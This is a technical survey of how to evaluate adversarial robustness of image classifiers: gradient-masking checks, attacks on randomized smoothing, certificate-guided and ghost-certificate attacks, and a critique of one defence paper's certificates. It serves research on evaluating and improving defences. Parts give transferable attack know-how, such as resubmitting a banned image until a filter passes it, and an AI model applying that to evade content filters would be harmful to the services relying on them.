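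The last row of the table matters most for anyone relying on AutoPGD. AutoAttack, which includes AutoPGD, left 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. After Zhang and colleagues removed CrossMax and averaged enough gradients, AutoPGD with ordinary cross-entropy left only 16.4%. With only 100 images, the figures are uncertain by several points, but this is much smaller than the drop of about 45 points.

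Two simple checks would have revealed the problem earlier. Plots of the loss around an image were full of sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues fixed the noise. They also ran a unit test designed by Zimmermann and colleagues, which retrains the network's final layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation's attack found that example in only 60% of cases, so its failure to find adversarial examples elsewhere can't support a claim that none exist.

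The attack in Zhang and colleagues' first report ran in several stages and mistakenly measured epsilon from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the perturbations could exceed the limit. Fort found the bug. The corrected attack saves its adversarial images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the defence.

### A smooth network that hides its gradients

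Ensemble Everything Everywhere has random noise and a sorting step, both obvious reasons to distrust its gradients, but a defence can mask gradients without either. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They trained only this front end against PGD, for at most one epoch and with a very low learning rate. The combined network is fully differentiable, and the front end has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow.

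On 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, a standard ResNet-18 with the front end had 91% clean accuracy. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts reduced this only to 88%, and AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks to 75%. Square Attack reduced it to 1%. The front end hardly changes the image, so Boytsov and colleagues ignored it when computing gradients but kept it when making predictions. With that one change, PGD reduced accuracy to zero.

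They also combined three such networks into an ensemble that uses a randomly chosen member for each prediction. Square Attack left this ensemble with 74% accuracy, because random changes of network disrupt the attack's comparisons between scores. The most extreme result came from an ensemble whose classifiers had also been adversarially trained at 2/255. AutoPGD with averaged gradients, followed by Square Attack, left it with 90.8% accuracy, but adversarial images made without the front ends reduced that to 18.2%. The 90.8% figure is far above the best on RobustBench, which should itself make an evaluator suspicious.

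### Why AutoPGD and ACG can fail together

AutoPGD and ACG choose their directions differently, but both rely on the gradient of the same loss. If a colour value has zero gradient at every image the search visits, neither attack changes it. In AutoPGD, both the gradient step and the momentum are zero for that value. In ACG, the direction is a sum of past gradients, so it is also zero for that value, whatever β is. If the gradients are misleading instead of zero, ACG combines several misleading gradients.

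Tramèr and colleagues make the same point about basic iterative steps, PGD and PGD with momentum, three older attacks so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too. Boytsov and colleagues' results show that adding more gradient attacks may make little difference. They tested a single network with a front end and adversarial training at 2/255. Its robust accuracy was 92.6% under AutoPGD with cross-entropy, 92.4% after adding targeted AutoPGD and FAB, and 41.0% after also adding Square Attack.

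Tramèr and colleagues did not test ACG, and its longer moves might sometimes take it past a local obstacle that stops AutoPGD. Still, similar results from AutoPGD and ACG are weak evidence that a defence is robust, because both attacks use the gradient of a loss. HopSkipJump uses neither the gradient nor the loss, so it is a more independent check. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks of its kind can match gradient-based ones if labels are consistent and the attack has enough queries to converge.

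### Checks that expose a weak attack

A white-box attack can use the model's gradients, so it should normally do better than a black-box attack that sees only scores. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Boytsov and colleagues measured 42% robust accuracy under PGD and 53% under a version that estimates gradients from scores. Croce and Hein found the reverse on k-Winners-Take-All, where the black-box Square Attack left 20.44% robust accuracy and targeted AutoPGD left 32.34%. When a black-box attack does better, it is a strong sign of masked gradients, though a poor choice of loss for the white-box attack can also cause this. Gradients may still be masked when the white-box attack does better, because a random ensemble can defeat both attacks.

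**Larger perturbations.** At an l-infinity epsilon of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square. The classifier has to give that square one label, so on CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of images in ten classes, robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. A higher measured accuracy means the attack missed adversarial examples.

One of the thirteen defences, which combined classifiers using error-correcting codes, reported nearly 40% at this epsilon. Its developers saw accuracy fall as epsilon grew and took this as evidence against gradient masking, but it had not fallen far enough. Accuracy stayed high because a series of logarithms and exponentials made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations, changed the loss and ran the attack several times for each target class, which reduced robust accuracy at an epsilon of 0.031 from a reported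 57% to under 5%. Boytsov and colleagues' networks failed the check even more clearly, as they still classified some attacked images correctly at an epsilon of 1, where the attacker may replace the image with any other.

If robust accuracy keeps falling as an attack uses more steps, restarts or noise samples, the search has not finished. After attacking the defence made of detectors, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps to 200 and used ten restarts, which lowered robust accuracy by only one more point. Such a small drop is reassuring for a simple defence with no sign of gradient masking, but it would mean little for the denoising front end, where all five restarts of PGD followed the same useless gradients.

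An attack designed for a defence should do better than one that ignores it. In the original evaluation of Mixup Inference with an adversarially trained network, the two did about equally well, and the adaptive attack turned out to be badly designed. There is a similar warning sign in the results for the score-distorting defence that Javeri and colleagues proposed in 2026, where both adaptive attacks on the defence did worse than ordinary Square Attack.

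### Which checks recent papers report

Some of these checks now appear in papers on new defences. Dhar and colleagues, whose 2026 defence adds noise inside the network, run AutoPGD with cross-entropy and targeted DLR losses and five restarts, and also run AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10 they plot robust accuracy for epsilons from 0.01 to 0.08 and for 10 to 100 steps. These plots can show whether the search is still improving, but even the largest epsilon, 0.08 (about 20/255), is too small for the grey-square check.

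Dhar and colleagues' treatment of noise is a greater concern. They keep the internal noise fixed while the attack generates adversarial images, then test those images with fresh noise. The attack can therefore succeed against one draw of the noise and fail against the next. They attribute the failure of long attacks to the changing noise, but adversarial examples may still exist even if the noise makes them harder to find. An attack that averages over many draws at each step would help show whether such examples are absent or just hard to find, as it did for Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

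Two of their tables also share figures that need explaining. On chest X-rays at 8/255, the defence has 88.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 2.33 under both AutoPGD and PGD. The figures for the two attacks also match at 16/255 and on a second medical dataset, while every competing defence does worse under AutoPGD than under PGD. Two different attacks on a random network are unlikely to produce identical figures, so one table may repeat the other's results by mistake.

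Wang's 2026 test of a replacement final layer goes further, because its adapted AutoPGD and Square Attack check for both masked gradients and attacks on the wrong component. The 2025 paper on block reflector layers compares accuracy under AutoAttack with certified accuracy, which can't show that the accuracy under attack overstates robustness.

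## When attack results understate robustness or contradict a certificate

A valid adversarial example proves that the classifier is not robust at that image, however the attacker found it, whereas a failed attack proves little. A better search therefore cannot make a defence look weaker than it is. Evaluations understate robustness when they count something other than a valid adversarial example as a success, such as a perturbation over the limit, an abstention, an error the classifier made before the attack, or a single chance error by a randomised classifier.

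### Errors in counting successes

In an invented test with 1,000 images, the defence is a smoothed classifier with a claimed certified accuracy of 50% at an l2 radius of 0.5. It classifies 800 images correctly before any attack, and the attack program then reports 500 successes.

| What the program counted | Images | Valid adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified before the attack | 200 | No |
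| Perturbation longer than 0.5 | 60 | No |
| Classifier abstained | 40 | Depends on the claim |
| Misclassified within 0.5 | 200 | Yes |

Counting only the valid examples, robust accuracy is 60%, or 56% if abstentions count as failures, and neither figure contradicts the claim about radius 0.5. Subtracting all 500 from the 800 correct images gives 30%, which would refute the certificates if it were right. However, this subtraction counts the first 200 twice, since they were never among the 800, and it includes 60 perturbations that exceed the radius. The evaluator should still rerun the attack on those 60 images within the limit, since shorter perturbations may succeed on some of them.

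Perturbations often exceed the limit because of a change of scale. Many CIFAR-10 networks begin by subtracting the average colour value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about a quarter of the full range. If a certified radius of 0.5 applies to these rescaled values, it covers only about 0.125 on the original scale, so an attack that uses 0.5 on the original scale goes to about four times the certified radius. Saving an adversarial image with 8-bit colours also adds a rounding error, typically of l2 length 0.06, which turns a perturbation of exactly 0.5 into one of about 0.504.

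Testing in a different norm from the certificate's can produce the same kind of false alarm. For example, an l-infinity attack at 8/255 can move an image much further in l2 than its certificate covers. Cullen and colleagues note that an l2 certificate guarantees robustness only to l1 perturbations up to the same size, so an l1 attack of length 2 may succeed without contradicting an l2 radius of 0.5.

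How to treat abstentions depends on what happens next. An abstention causes a delay if a person then checks the image, but it may be all the attacker needs if the system falls back on an undefended network. Vo, Haq and colleagues, in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, ran attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class and reported abstentions separately, as denial of service. Against one smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5, their attack caused abstentions on 84% of images at an l2 limit of 2, so at most 16% can have reached the chosen class. A single combined success rate would have hidden this difference.

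### One error in many tries

A randomised classifier can get an image wrong on one call and right on the next. Suppose it misclassifies an image 5% of the time and its answers are independent. The probability of at least one error is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, over 20 calls, and 99.4% over 100 calls.

Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. They measured it on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each, grouping the answers into votes of various sizes and calculating how often several votes in a row would all be correct. Accuracy fell as the number of votes in a row grew, even with the usual 100 copies per vote. A version with fixed noise kept the same accuracy because it always gives the same answer for the same image.

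Fixed noise does not remove the errors, though. If a random classifier misclassifies each of 100 images 5% of the time, an attacker with 20 tries per image would see an error on about 64 of them. With fixed noise, the classifier would misclassify only about five, but it would do so every time, and an attacker who found one could keep using it.

An attack that succeeds through repeated tries is a real security failure if queries are easy and carry little risk, and one wrong answer is enough. For example, a user can resubmit a banned picture to an upload filter until it gets through. The threat is smaller if the service limits attempts or stores its first answer for each image. The errors do not refute a smoothing certificate in either case, because the certificate covers only the most frequent answer.

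The same arithmetic can distort a laboratory test. Many attack programs check the label after each step and stop at the first error. A 100-step attack on the classifier above would report success 99.4% of the time even if it never changed the image. As a control, the evaluator can submit the unaltered image as many times as the attack called the classifier. If this produces an error about as often as the attack does, the perturbation has contributed little. To measure the perturbation's effect, the evaluator should classify the final image many times with fresh noise.

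Abstention reduces this problem, but the classifier returns fewer predictions. Suppose the classifier assigns 60% of noisy copies to the correct class and the rest to one other class, which is enough for a small certified radius. A plain majority vote over 100 copies picks the wrong class in about 1.7% of runs, so 100 tries have an 82% chance of producing at least one such error. Under the abstention rule of Cohen and colleagues, the classifier returns the wrong class only if that class gets at least 67 votes, which happens in fewer than one run in ten million. However, it then abstains in about nine runs out of ten.

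### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

Deterministic networks avoid the problem of repeated tries, but an evaluator still rarely learns a network's true robust accuracy. Usually the evaluator knows only that it lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

The table compares certified and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 for seven-layer networks. The figures for PGD, IBP and MTL-IBP come from Mao and colleagues. Those for AD-CERT and CC-DIST come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

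| Limit | Training method | Clean | Certified | Under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% | about 72 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 |
| 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.04% | 59.80% | 69.97% | 10.17 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% | about 36 |
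| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% | 0.20 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% | 0.61 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 |
| 8/255 | CC-DIST | 54.32% | 34.55% | 35.69% | 1.14 |

IBP trains a network on interval bounds alone, while MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the PGD loss and the interval-bound loss. AD-CERT and CC-DIST also use interval bounds, but AD-CERT trains the network to match the class probabilities of an adversarially trained teacher, and CC-DIST trains it to match the teacher's internal features. The "about 0%" for PGD is based on the ten images that the verifier tried and failed to certify.

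The attacks differ too. Melis and colleagues used AutoAttack on both of their networks. Mao and colleagues used it only on the PGD networks and attacked the others with PGD plus a search built into their verifier, which repeatedly divides the problem into smaller cases. They describe the two tests as similarly strong, with PGD plus the search slightly stronger on networks trained for certification.

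For AD-CERT at 8/255, the gap of 0.85 points is 85 of the 10,000 test images, which the verifier could not prove robust and AutoAttack could not break. Each is either robust without a proof or has an adversarial example that AutoAttack missed. The gap does not show how many belong to each group, but it limits both kinds of error to 85 images.

The gap also depends on how the network was trained. Mao and colleagues estimated how many neurons switch on or off as the input moves around the allowed region. Each switch changes the slope of the loss, which makes both gradient attacks and proofs harder. On MNIST, their estimate was about a third as large for an IBP-trained network as for an adversarially trained one, and their CIFAR-10 results were consistent with this. The small gaps for IBP therefore show that the attack worked well on networks that are unusually easy to attack and verify, but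 they are weaker evidence of how well it works on a PGD-trained network.

Ranking networks by certified accuracy alone can also be misleading. At 2/255, AD-CERT is about five points ahead of CC-DIST in certified accuracy but more than a point behind under AutoAttack. CC-DIST's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 59.80% to 69.97%, which includes all the possible values for AD-CERT, so these numbers don't show which network is more robust.

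Some comparisons between a certificate and an attack result are conclusive. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet, a network built so that its outputs cannot change quickly, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, higher than the PGD network's 35.93% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack can only lower the PGD network's figure, and no attack within this limit can bring SortNet below its certified accuracy. SortNet is therefore the more robust of the two at 8/255, although its clean accuracy is 24 points lower.

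The gap is much larger between the best certified network and the best network on an attack leaderboard. SortNet's 40.39% is 33 points below the 73.71% of the top network on RobustBench. This difference comes partly from the networks themselves, since the methods that make proofs possible usually reduce accuracy, but not always. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found that plain IBP beat training with ten-step PGD against attacks at large perturbation limits on CIFAR-10, at least with shallower networks and longer training.

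### When an attack succeeds inside the certified radius

An adversarial example inside a certified radius would contradict the certificate, but most apparent cases have a simpler explanation. The first step is to check which classifier gave the wrong answer. A smoothing certificate covers the ideal smoothed classifier, so to contradict it, the wrong class must win a vote over many fresh noise samples. An error by the base network, by a vote over few samples or by a version with fixed noise does not refute the certificate.

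Next, the evaluator should recompute the distance between the stored original and adversarial images, in the certificate's norm and on its scale, instead of relying on the distance the attack program recorded. If the classifier resizes or rescales its input, the evaluator should also check whether the certificate covers the image before or after that step.

The permitted error probability of a smoothing certificate also allows up to ten false certificates on average over the full test set. The chance of 25 or more is below one in ten thousand, so 25 contradictions would point to a fault. For a single image, the evaluator can repeat the certification with new noise. If the radius is still too large, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Bound propagation has no permitted error probability, so one confirmed counterexample shows that something is wrong.

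The remaining explanations are rounding error and a mistake in the proof or the program. Mistakes in code can go unnoticed for years. Mao and colleagues found two faults in how published certified-training programs handle batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs using averages over many images, and they note that finding these faults requires reading the code closely. The faults made training less effective but did not invalidate any certificate. Errors in a certification program can be just as hard to find. A useful test is to run the program on a linear classifier, for which an exact formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Any certified radius larger than that distance is wrong.

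### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers only approximately, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may fail once a computer rounds the results. Suppose the true distance to the decision boundary is 2/3 and a program rounds it to four decimal places, reporting a radius of 0.6667. A perturbation of length 0.66668 is inside the reported radius but can cross the boundary.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that rounding errors can invalidate real certificates. It introduces a search for adversarial examples just inside the computed radius, with perturbation sizes that sometimes differ from the radius only in the 13th decimal place. PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack cannot find these examples because there are far too many floating-point numbers to check, and the harmful rounding errors do not necessarily lie in the direction of the gradient. A failed AutoPGD or ACG attack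 therefore does not rule out such errors.

Such an example disproves the certificate as stated, but it usually has little effect on certified accuracy. If the program reports a radius of 0.61 and the true one is shorter by one part in a trillion, the image is still certified at 0.5. Only images whose reported radius almost exactly equals the test radius could change the certified accuracy. A program can avoid the error by rounding every step of its calculation towards a smaller radius.

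Rounding can also affect the network's own predictions. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies certificates that limit how fast the gap between two class scores can shrink as the image changes. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 and the certified limit is 2 per unit of distance. At a distance of 1, the lead is still at least 1. If the lead really falls by at most 1.4, the certificate has overestimated the fall by 0.6, which brings the total margin to 1.6. The rounding errors in the leads before and after the perturbation would together have to exceed this margin to cause a contradiction.

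The paper finds that rounding errors are very small in ordinarily trained networks that use single-precision numbers, and that most certified images pass by a wide margin. The certificates are therefore reliable in practice for these networks, but the certification program doesn't check how large the rounding errors are. Complete verifiers are more vulnerable to these errors because their bounds are exact, which removes the extra 0.6 in the example. Researchers have found false certificates from such verifiers.

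### Using certificates to find closer adversarial examples

An attacker can exploit a certificate without breaking it. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, use certified radii to guide a search for small perturbations that lie just outside them. Their attack has white-box access and works on the smoothed classifier's estimated class probabilities. It calculates the certified radius at its current image, within which the label cannot change, and takes a step slightly longer than that radius in the direction that most reduces the top class's lead over the runner-up. Each later step must end outside every region that the attack has already certified.

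Once the label changes, the misclassified image usually has its own certified radius, and every image within that radius has the same wrong label. The attack can therefore move almost that far back towards the original and still succeed.

Suppose the original image has a radius of 0.5 and the attack moves 0.55 away from it. The label is unchanged, and the new image has a radius of 0.3, so the attack moves out to a distance of 0.86. If the label is now wrong and the radius there is 0.1, the attack can move back to 0.77 without further checks. It repeats this until the steps become negligible.

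The table gives results for a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5. The last three columns cover successful attacks only, and "excess" is how far the perturbation's length exceeds the image's certified radius.

| Attack | Success rate | Median l2 length | Excess | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate-guided attack | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.53 |
| PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.17 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 98% | 3.13 | 432% | 3.18 |
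| AutoAttack | 94% | 4.00 | 493% | 28.37 |

AutoAttack did poorly partly because of how it was set up. It looks for any adversarial example within a preset limit on perturbation size, and the researchers did not try a wide range of limits because doing so would have taken too much computation. PGD is the more informative comparison. Using the certificates made the median perturbation about 10% shorter than PGD's and the search about four times as fast. With σ = 1.0, the median was 14% shorter.

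The 56% excess also helps to judge how tight the certificates are. If an image has a certified radius of 0.5, a perturbation of about 0.78 would typically fool the classifier, so the nearest adversarial example lies between those two values. On ImageNet the excess was 127%, though the attack succeeded on only 63% of images. Both excesses are far below the factor of 30 or more that Maho and colleagues found with label-only attacks they had not adapted to noise.

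Cullen and colleagues conclude that a service should keep its certificates and class probabilities secret and release only the predicted label. They acknowledge that this would not stop an attacker who builds a substitute network. It also would not stop anyone who has the network's weights, who could calculate the certificates directly. Their claim that certificates give an attacker's target only illusory security is stronger than their results support. The perturbations they found lie outside the certified radius, and on CIFAR-10 PGD found perturbations nearly as short without using certificates. Certificates helped more on ImageNet, where PGD's median perturbation was about twice as long as their attack's, although PGD succeeded on more images.

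### Ghost certificates

An attacker can also look for a misclassified image that has a large certified radius. For a smoothed classifier, this means moving the image far enough into another class's region that almost every noisy copy gets the wrong label. The certificate is still valid, because small further changes will not alter the prediction, but a user may take the large radius as a sign that the prediction is right.

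An earlier method, the Shadow Attack (2020), uses large perturbations designed to look natural. It penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, shifts in average colour and differences between the changes to the three colour channels. GhostCert, by Vo and colleagues, instead changes only the regions of the image that most influence the classifier. It divides the image into regions along natural boundaries, selects the most influential ones, and runs PGD on noisy copies of the image.

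The GhostCert tests used ImageNet, with 100 correctly classified and certified images for each classifier and noise level. Against an ensemble of three smoothed networks with σ = 0.25, GhostCert caused misclassification on nearly 100% of images, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to reach a chosen class and get a certificate for it, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of images and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%.

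In one GhostCert example, the original image has a certified radius of 0.40. GhostCert changes it by an l2 distance of 4 and gets a radius of 1.23 for the wrong class. The Shadow Attack needs a distance of 13.28 to get a radius of 1.14. At σ = 0.5, 1,000 unanimous votes would give a certified radius of 1.23, so the wrong class may have won every vote.

Vo and colleagues state that their attack does not invalidate the certificates. The original and altered images have different labels, so their certified regions cannot overlap, and the perturbation must be at least as long as the two radii combined (0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63). Its length is 4, so both certificates can hold. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, a perturbation of this length changes each value by only 2.6 colour steps, which a person could easily miss.

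The evidence that people miss GhostCert's changes is less complete. In a user study, participants compared altered images from GhostCert and the Shadow Attack, and chose GhostCert's as more natural between 58% and 74% of the time, depending on the size of the perturbation. This does not show that people would fail to notice the changes if they saw the original photograph alongside.

### What a certificate is worth to a defender

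In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that current certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". They think words such as "guarantee" and "certified defence" will lead users to trust a label that may be wrong and to neglect other protections. They also point out a certificate can help an attacker, as in the 2024 study.

They even say that the only reliable, actionable information a certification method currently provides is the absence of a certificate. The PGD-trained network at 2/255 counts against this, since 72.41% of the test images survived AutoAttack although the verifier certified none of the images it was run on. When a verifier often stops without an answer, a missing certificate is weak evidence that an image is vulnerable.

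Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is still better than none, but reply that a false sense of security could cancel the benefit. This risk is plausible, but they support it only by analogy with research on how people understand privacy guarantees, and nobody has measured it for robustness certificates.

The best reply to their main argument uses the certificate of the image that the defender receives. If that image has a certified radius of 0.6 and an attacker can have moved it by at most 0.5, the original lies inside the certified region and has the same predicted label. The attacker therefore cannot have changed the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the classifier would have got the original image wrong too. Cullen and colleagues concede that the prediction stays constant if the attacker's limit is known.

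Their objection still applies when nobody can enforce the limit. The GhostCert image above has a certified radius of 1.23, so a defender who assumed that attackers could move an image by at most 1 would accept its label, even though the attacker had moved it by 4.

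## A CIFAR-10 study that used all three attacks on a certified defence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, tested a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with AutoPGD, ACG, HopSkipJump and Square Attack. The defence did well against l1 and l2 attacks but badly against l-infinity attacks. Some of the certified accuracies the paper reports cannot be right if its radii use the usual 0-to-1 colour scale.

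### Copying a network and smoothing the copy

Li and colleagues' defence, DUCD (Distillation-based Universal Black-box model Defense), is for a company that wants a more robust version of its classifier but will not share the network's weights or training data. An outside defender sends images to the classifier, records its outputs and trains a second network, the surrogate, to imitate them, then smooths the surrogate.

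The surrogate's training loss adds up the absolute differences between the two networks' logits, so the company's service must return scores, not just labels. On CIFAR-10 the defender makes 20 million queries, enough to submit each of the 50,000 training images 400 times. A ResNet-18 surrogate reached 93.01% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 93.15% for the ResNet-34 it copied.

That surrogate trained on the original network's training images, which a company concerned about privacy might not provide. Li and colleagues therefore tested two other sources of images. When the original network trained on half of the CIFAR-10 training set and the surrogate trained on the other half, their accuracies were 89.92% and 89.67%. When the surrogate trained on CIFAR-10.1, a small separate collection of similar photographs, it reached 89.07%, about four points below the original.

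For comparison, Li and colleagues also smoothed the original network directly and called the result WUCD. At an l2 radius of 1.00, they report a certified accuracy of 49.15% for DUCD and 49.39% for WUCD, so copying seems to reduce certified accuracy very little.

"Universal" in the defence's name means it claims certificates for l1, l2 and l-infinity. Li and colleagues searched for the best noise distribution for each norm on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Neither Gaussian nor Laplace noise was best for any norm, but the CIFAR-10 experiments still used Laplace noise for l1 and Gaussian noise for l2 and l-infinity. The usual Gaussian formulas therefore apply to the l2 certificates.

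### The attack results

Li and colleagues summarise the white-box attacks, AutoPGD and ACG, as follows:

| Norm | ASR without the defence | ASR with DUCD |
|---|---|---|
| l1 and l2 | Rises to 90% as the perturbation grows | Below 20% |
| l-infinity | Close to 100% | Nearly 10 points lower |

WUCD performed about as well as DUCD. The black-box attacks, HopSkipJump and Square Attack, covered only l2 and l-infinity. DUCD again performed much like WUCD, and every defence did badly under l-infinity.

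Li and colleagues do not say whether the ASR counts images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, but it probably does not. In an earlier version of the method, the smoothed surrogate classified about 64% of unaltered images correctly. At that accuracy, an ASR over all images would be at least 36%, so it could not stay below 20%. If the ASR covers only the correctly classified 64%, a rate of 20% leaves a robust accuracy of about 51%.

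The low ASRs under l1 and l2 are weaker evidence than the high ones under l-infinity, because the paper omits most of the details that would show whether the attacks suited a smoothed classifier:

- **Noise.** Li and colleagues do not say whether AutoPGD and ACG averaged gradients over noisy copies, as an attack on a smoothed classifier should.
- **Steps and restarts.** They give neither for the white-box attacks.
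- **Queries.** They do not give HopSkipJump's query budget or say whether they adapted it to random labels.
- **The model attacked.** The attacks could have used the original network, the unsmoothed surrogate or the smoothed surrogate.

Under the threat model, the attacker knows the original network's structure, weights and training data, and can adapt attacks to the defence. But the "Adaptive Attacks" section, which reports the results, describes no change to any of the four attacks. If the attacks used an unsmoothed network, low success rates would be unsurprising.

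The software may also have weakened the attacks. Li and colleagues list the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox among their tools, so the l1 and l2 versions of ACG may well have come from it. Even if the rest of the set-up were sound, an l1 success rate below 20% would need checking with another implementation, because of the toolbox's default step size and its poor AutoPGD results in AttackBench.

### Why the l-infinity attacks succeeded

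Li and colleagues blame the certification process. They argue that smoothing protects only inputs that pass certification, and that few inputs pass under l-infinity attacks, which make "highly localized and precise perturbations".

This explanation has several problems. An l-infinity attack normally changes almost every colour value by a small amount, which is the opposite of a localised perturbation. Certification also does not change the classifier's vote, and an image without a certificate may still be robust. According to the paper's figures, about as many images pass certification under l-infinity as under l2.

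The difference between the norms is a simpler explanation, because an ordinary l-infinity attack can move an image much further in l2 than a Gaussian certificate covers. Li and colleagues conclude that smoothing can in theory defend against every norm but fails against l-infinity in practice. However, Yang and colleagues, among others, had already proved that smoothing gives only very small l-infinity certificates for images of this size, in a paper that Li and colleagues cite.

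Li and colleagues also propose using certification as a filter that passes only certified inputs to the classifier. More than 90% of inputs passed at the noise levels they tried, which they take as a sign that the filter does not reject clean images. This pass rate does not show that the filter stops attacks, because an adversarial image can have a valid certificate for the wrong class.

### Does the CIFAR-10.1 surrogate resist attacks?

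The surrogate trained on CIFAR-10.1 was an outlier in the l-infinity results, with a white-box ASR below 50%. Nothing in its training would obviously make it more robust. It is less accurate than the surrogate trained on CIFAR-10, and its reported certified accuracy is lower at most radii.

Li and colleagues suggest that the attacks lost strength because the surrogate and the original network were trained on different data. This makes sense if they made the adversarial images on one network and tested them on another, since such images usually transfer less well between networks that are less alike. An attacker who computed gradients on the CIFAR-10.1 surrogate itself would not have this problem, whatever data it was trained on.

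Poor transfer is therefore a likely explanation, but the paper does not establish it. Masked gradients or different attack settings could produce the same result. If poor transfer is the cause, the result is weak evidence of how robust this surrogate is to an attacker who has its weights. That would also cast doubt on the low ASRs under l1 and l2, since those attacks would probably have used the wrong network too.

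### The l-infinity certificates

The table gives DUCD's certified accuracy at five radii.

| Norm | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 76.68% | 65.33% | 49.50% | 33.74% | 25.54% |
| l2 | 76.00% | 64.28% | 49.15% | 33.20% | 26.71% |
| l-infinity | 76.11% | 64.54% | 49.20% | 34.01% | 26.42% |

The l2 and l-infinity rows differ by at most 1.5 points, even at the radii omitted here. With Gaussian noise they should be very far apart, because certifying an l-infinity radius of 1.00 would require an l2 radius of 55.4.

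The grey-square check for weak attacks also works on certificates, and it shows that the l-infinity figures are impossible if colour values run from 0 to 1. Suppose images of a cat and a truck are both classified correctly and have certified radii above 0.5. The plain grey image lies within both radii, so the classifier would have to label it both a cat and a truck, which means at least one certificate is wrong.

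All images with valid radii above 0.5 must therefore share one predicted class, which limits certified accuracy above that radius to 10%, or slightly more in the random sample of 500 images that Li and colleagues used. They report certified accuracies of 55.26% at a radius of 0.75 and 49.20% at 1.00. Any two images are at most 1 apart in l-infinity, so a certificate with a radius of 3.00 extends three times as far as it needs to cover every possible image.

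The attack results also conflict with these certificates. If 49.20% of images are correctly classified and certified at 1.00, no l-infinity attack up to that size can succeed on more than 50.8%, but Li and colleagues report an ASR of about 90% with the defence. Both figures can be right only if they describe different classifiers or use different scales.

The SVHN results are very different. Li and colleagues summarise each row of certified accuracies by the area under its curve. For Gaussian noise on SVHN, the area is 1.424 under l2 and 0.071 under l-infinity. On CIFAR-10, DUCD's areas are 1.162 and 1.156. Images in both datasets have 3,072 colour values, so image size does not explain why the l-infinity area is a twentieth of the l2 area on SVHN but almost equal to it on CIFAR-10.

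### The l2 certificates and the smoothing baseline

The l2 certificates don't violate a geometric rule of this kind, but they are surprisingly large. Li and colleagues used 4,000 noisy copies per image and noise levels up to σ = 1. With the usual error probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 2.92, yet they report a certified accuracy of 26.71% at a radius of 3.00. Certifying that radius would take about 5,100 unanimous votes.

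They do not state their error probability. If it were 0.01, the cap would be 3.05, and a radius of 3.00 would be possible only for images on which all 4,000 votes agree. More than a quarter of the test images would have to meet that condition under heavy noise. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, the classifier with σ = 1 classified only 47% of unaltered images correctly.

The baseline figures are also high. Li and colleagues compare DUCD with ordinary randomised smoothing of the original network, citing Cohen and colleagues' method. The table compares their l2 results with those in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, which quotes Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracies and reports its own.

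| Source and classifier | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, as quoted by Salman and colleagues | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 7% | 4% |
| Salman and colleagues, best at each radius | 81% | 63% | 52% | 40% | 19% | 17% |
| Li and colleagues, ordinary smoothing | 75.41% | 65.20% | 57.11% | 45.40% | 33.52% | 31.16% |
| Li and colleagues, DUCD | 76.00% | 64.28% | 55.88% | 49.15% | 33.20% | 32.19% |

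The ordinary smoothing baseline has about twice the certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reported for the same method at radius 1.00, and almost eight times as much at 2.25. At radii of 0.50 and above, it also beats the best networks of Salman and colleagues, which used adversarial training and, in some cases, extra data. With 500 test images, chance typically changes certified accuracy by about two percentage points, which is too little to explain these differences.

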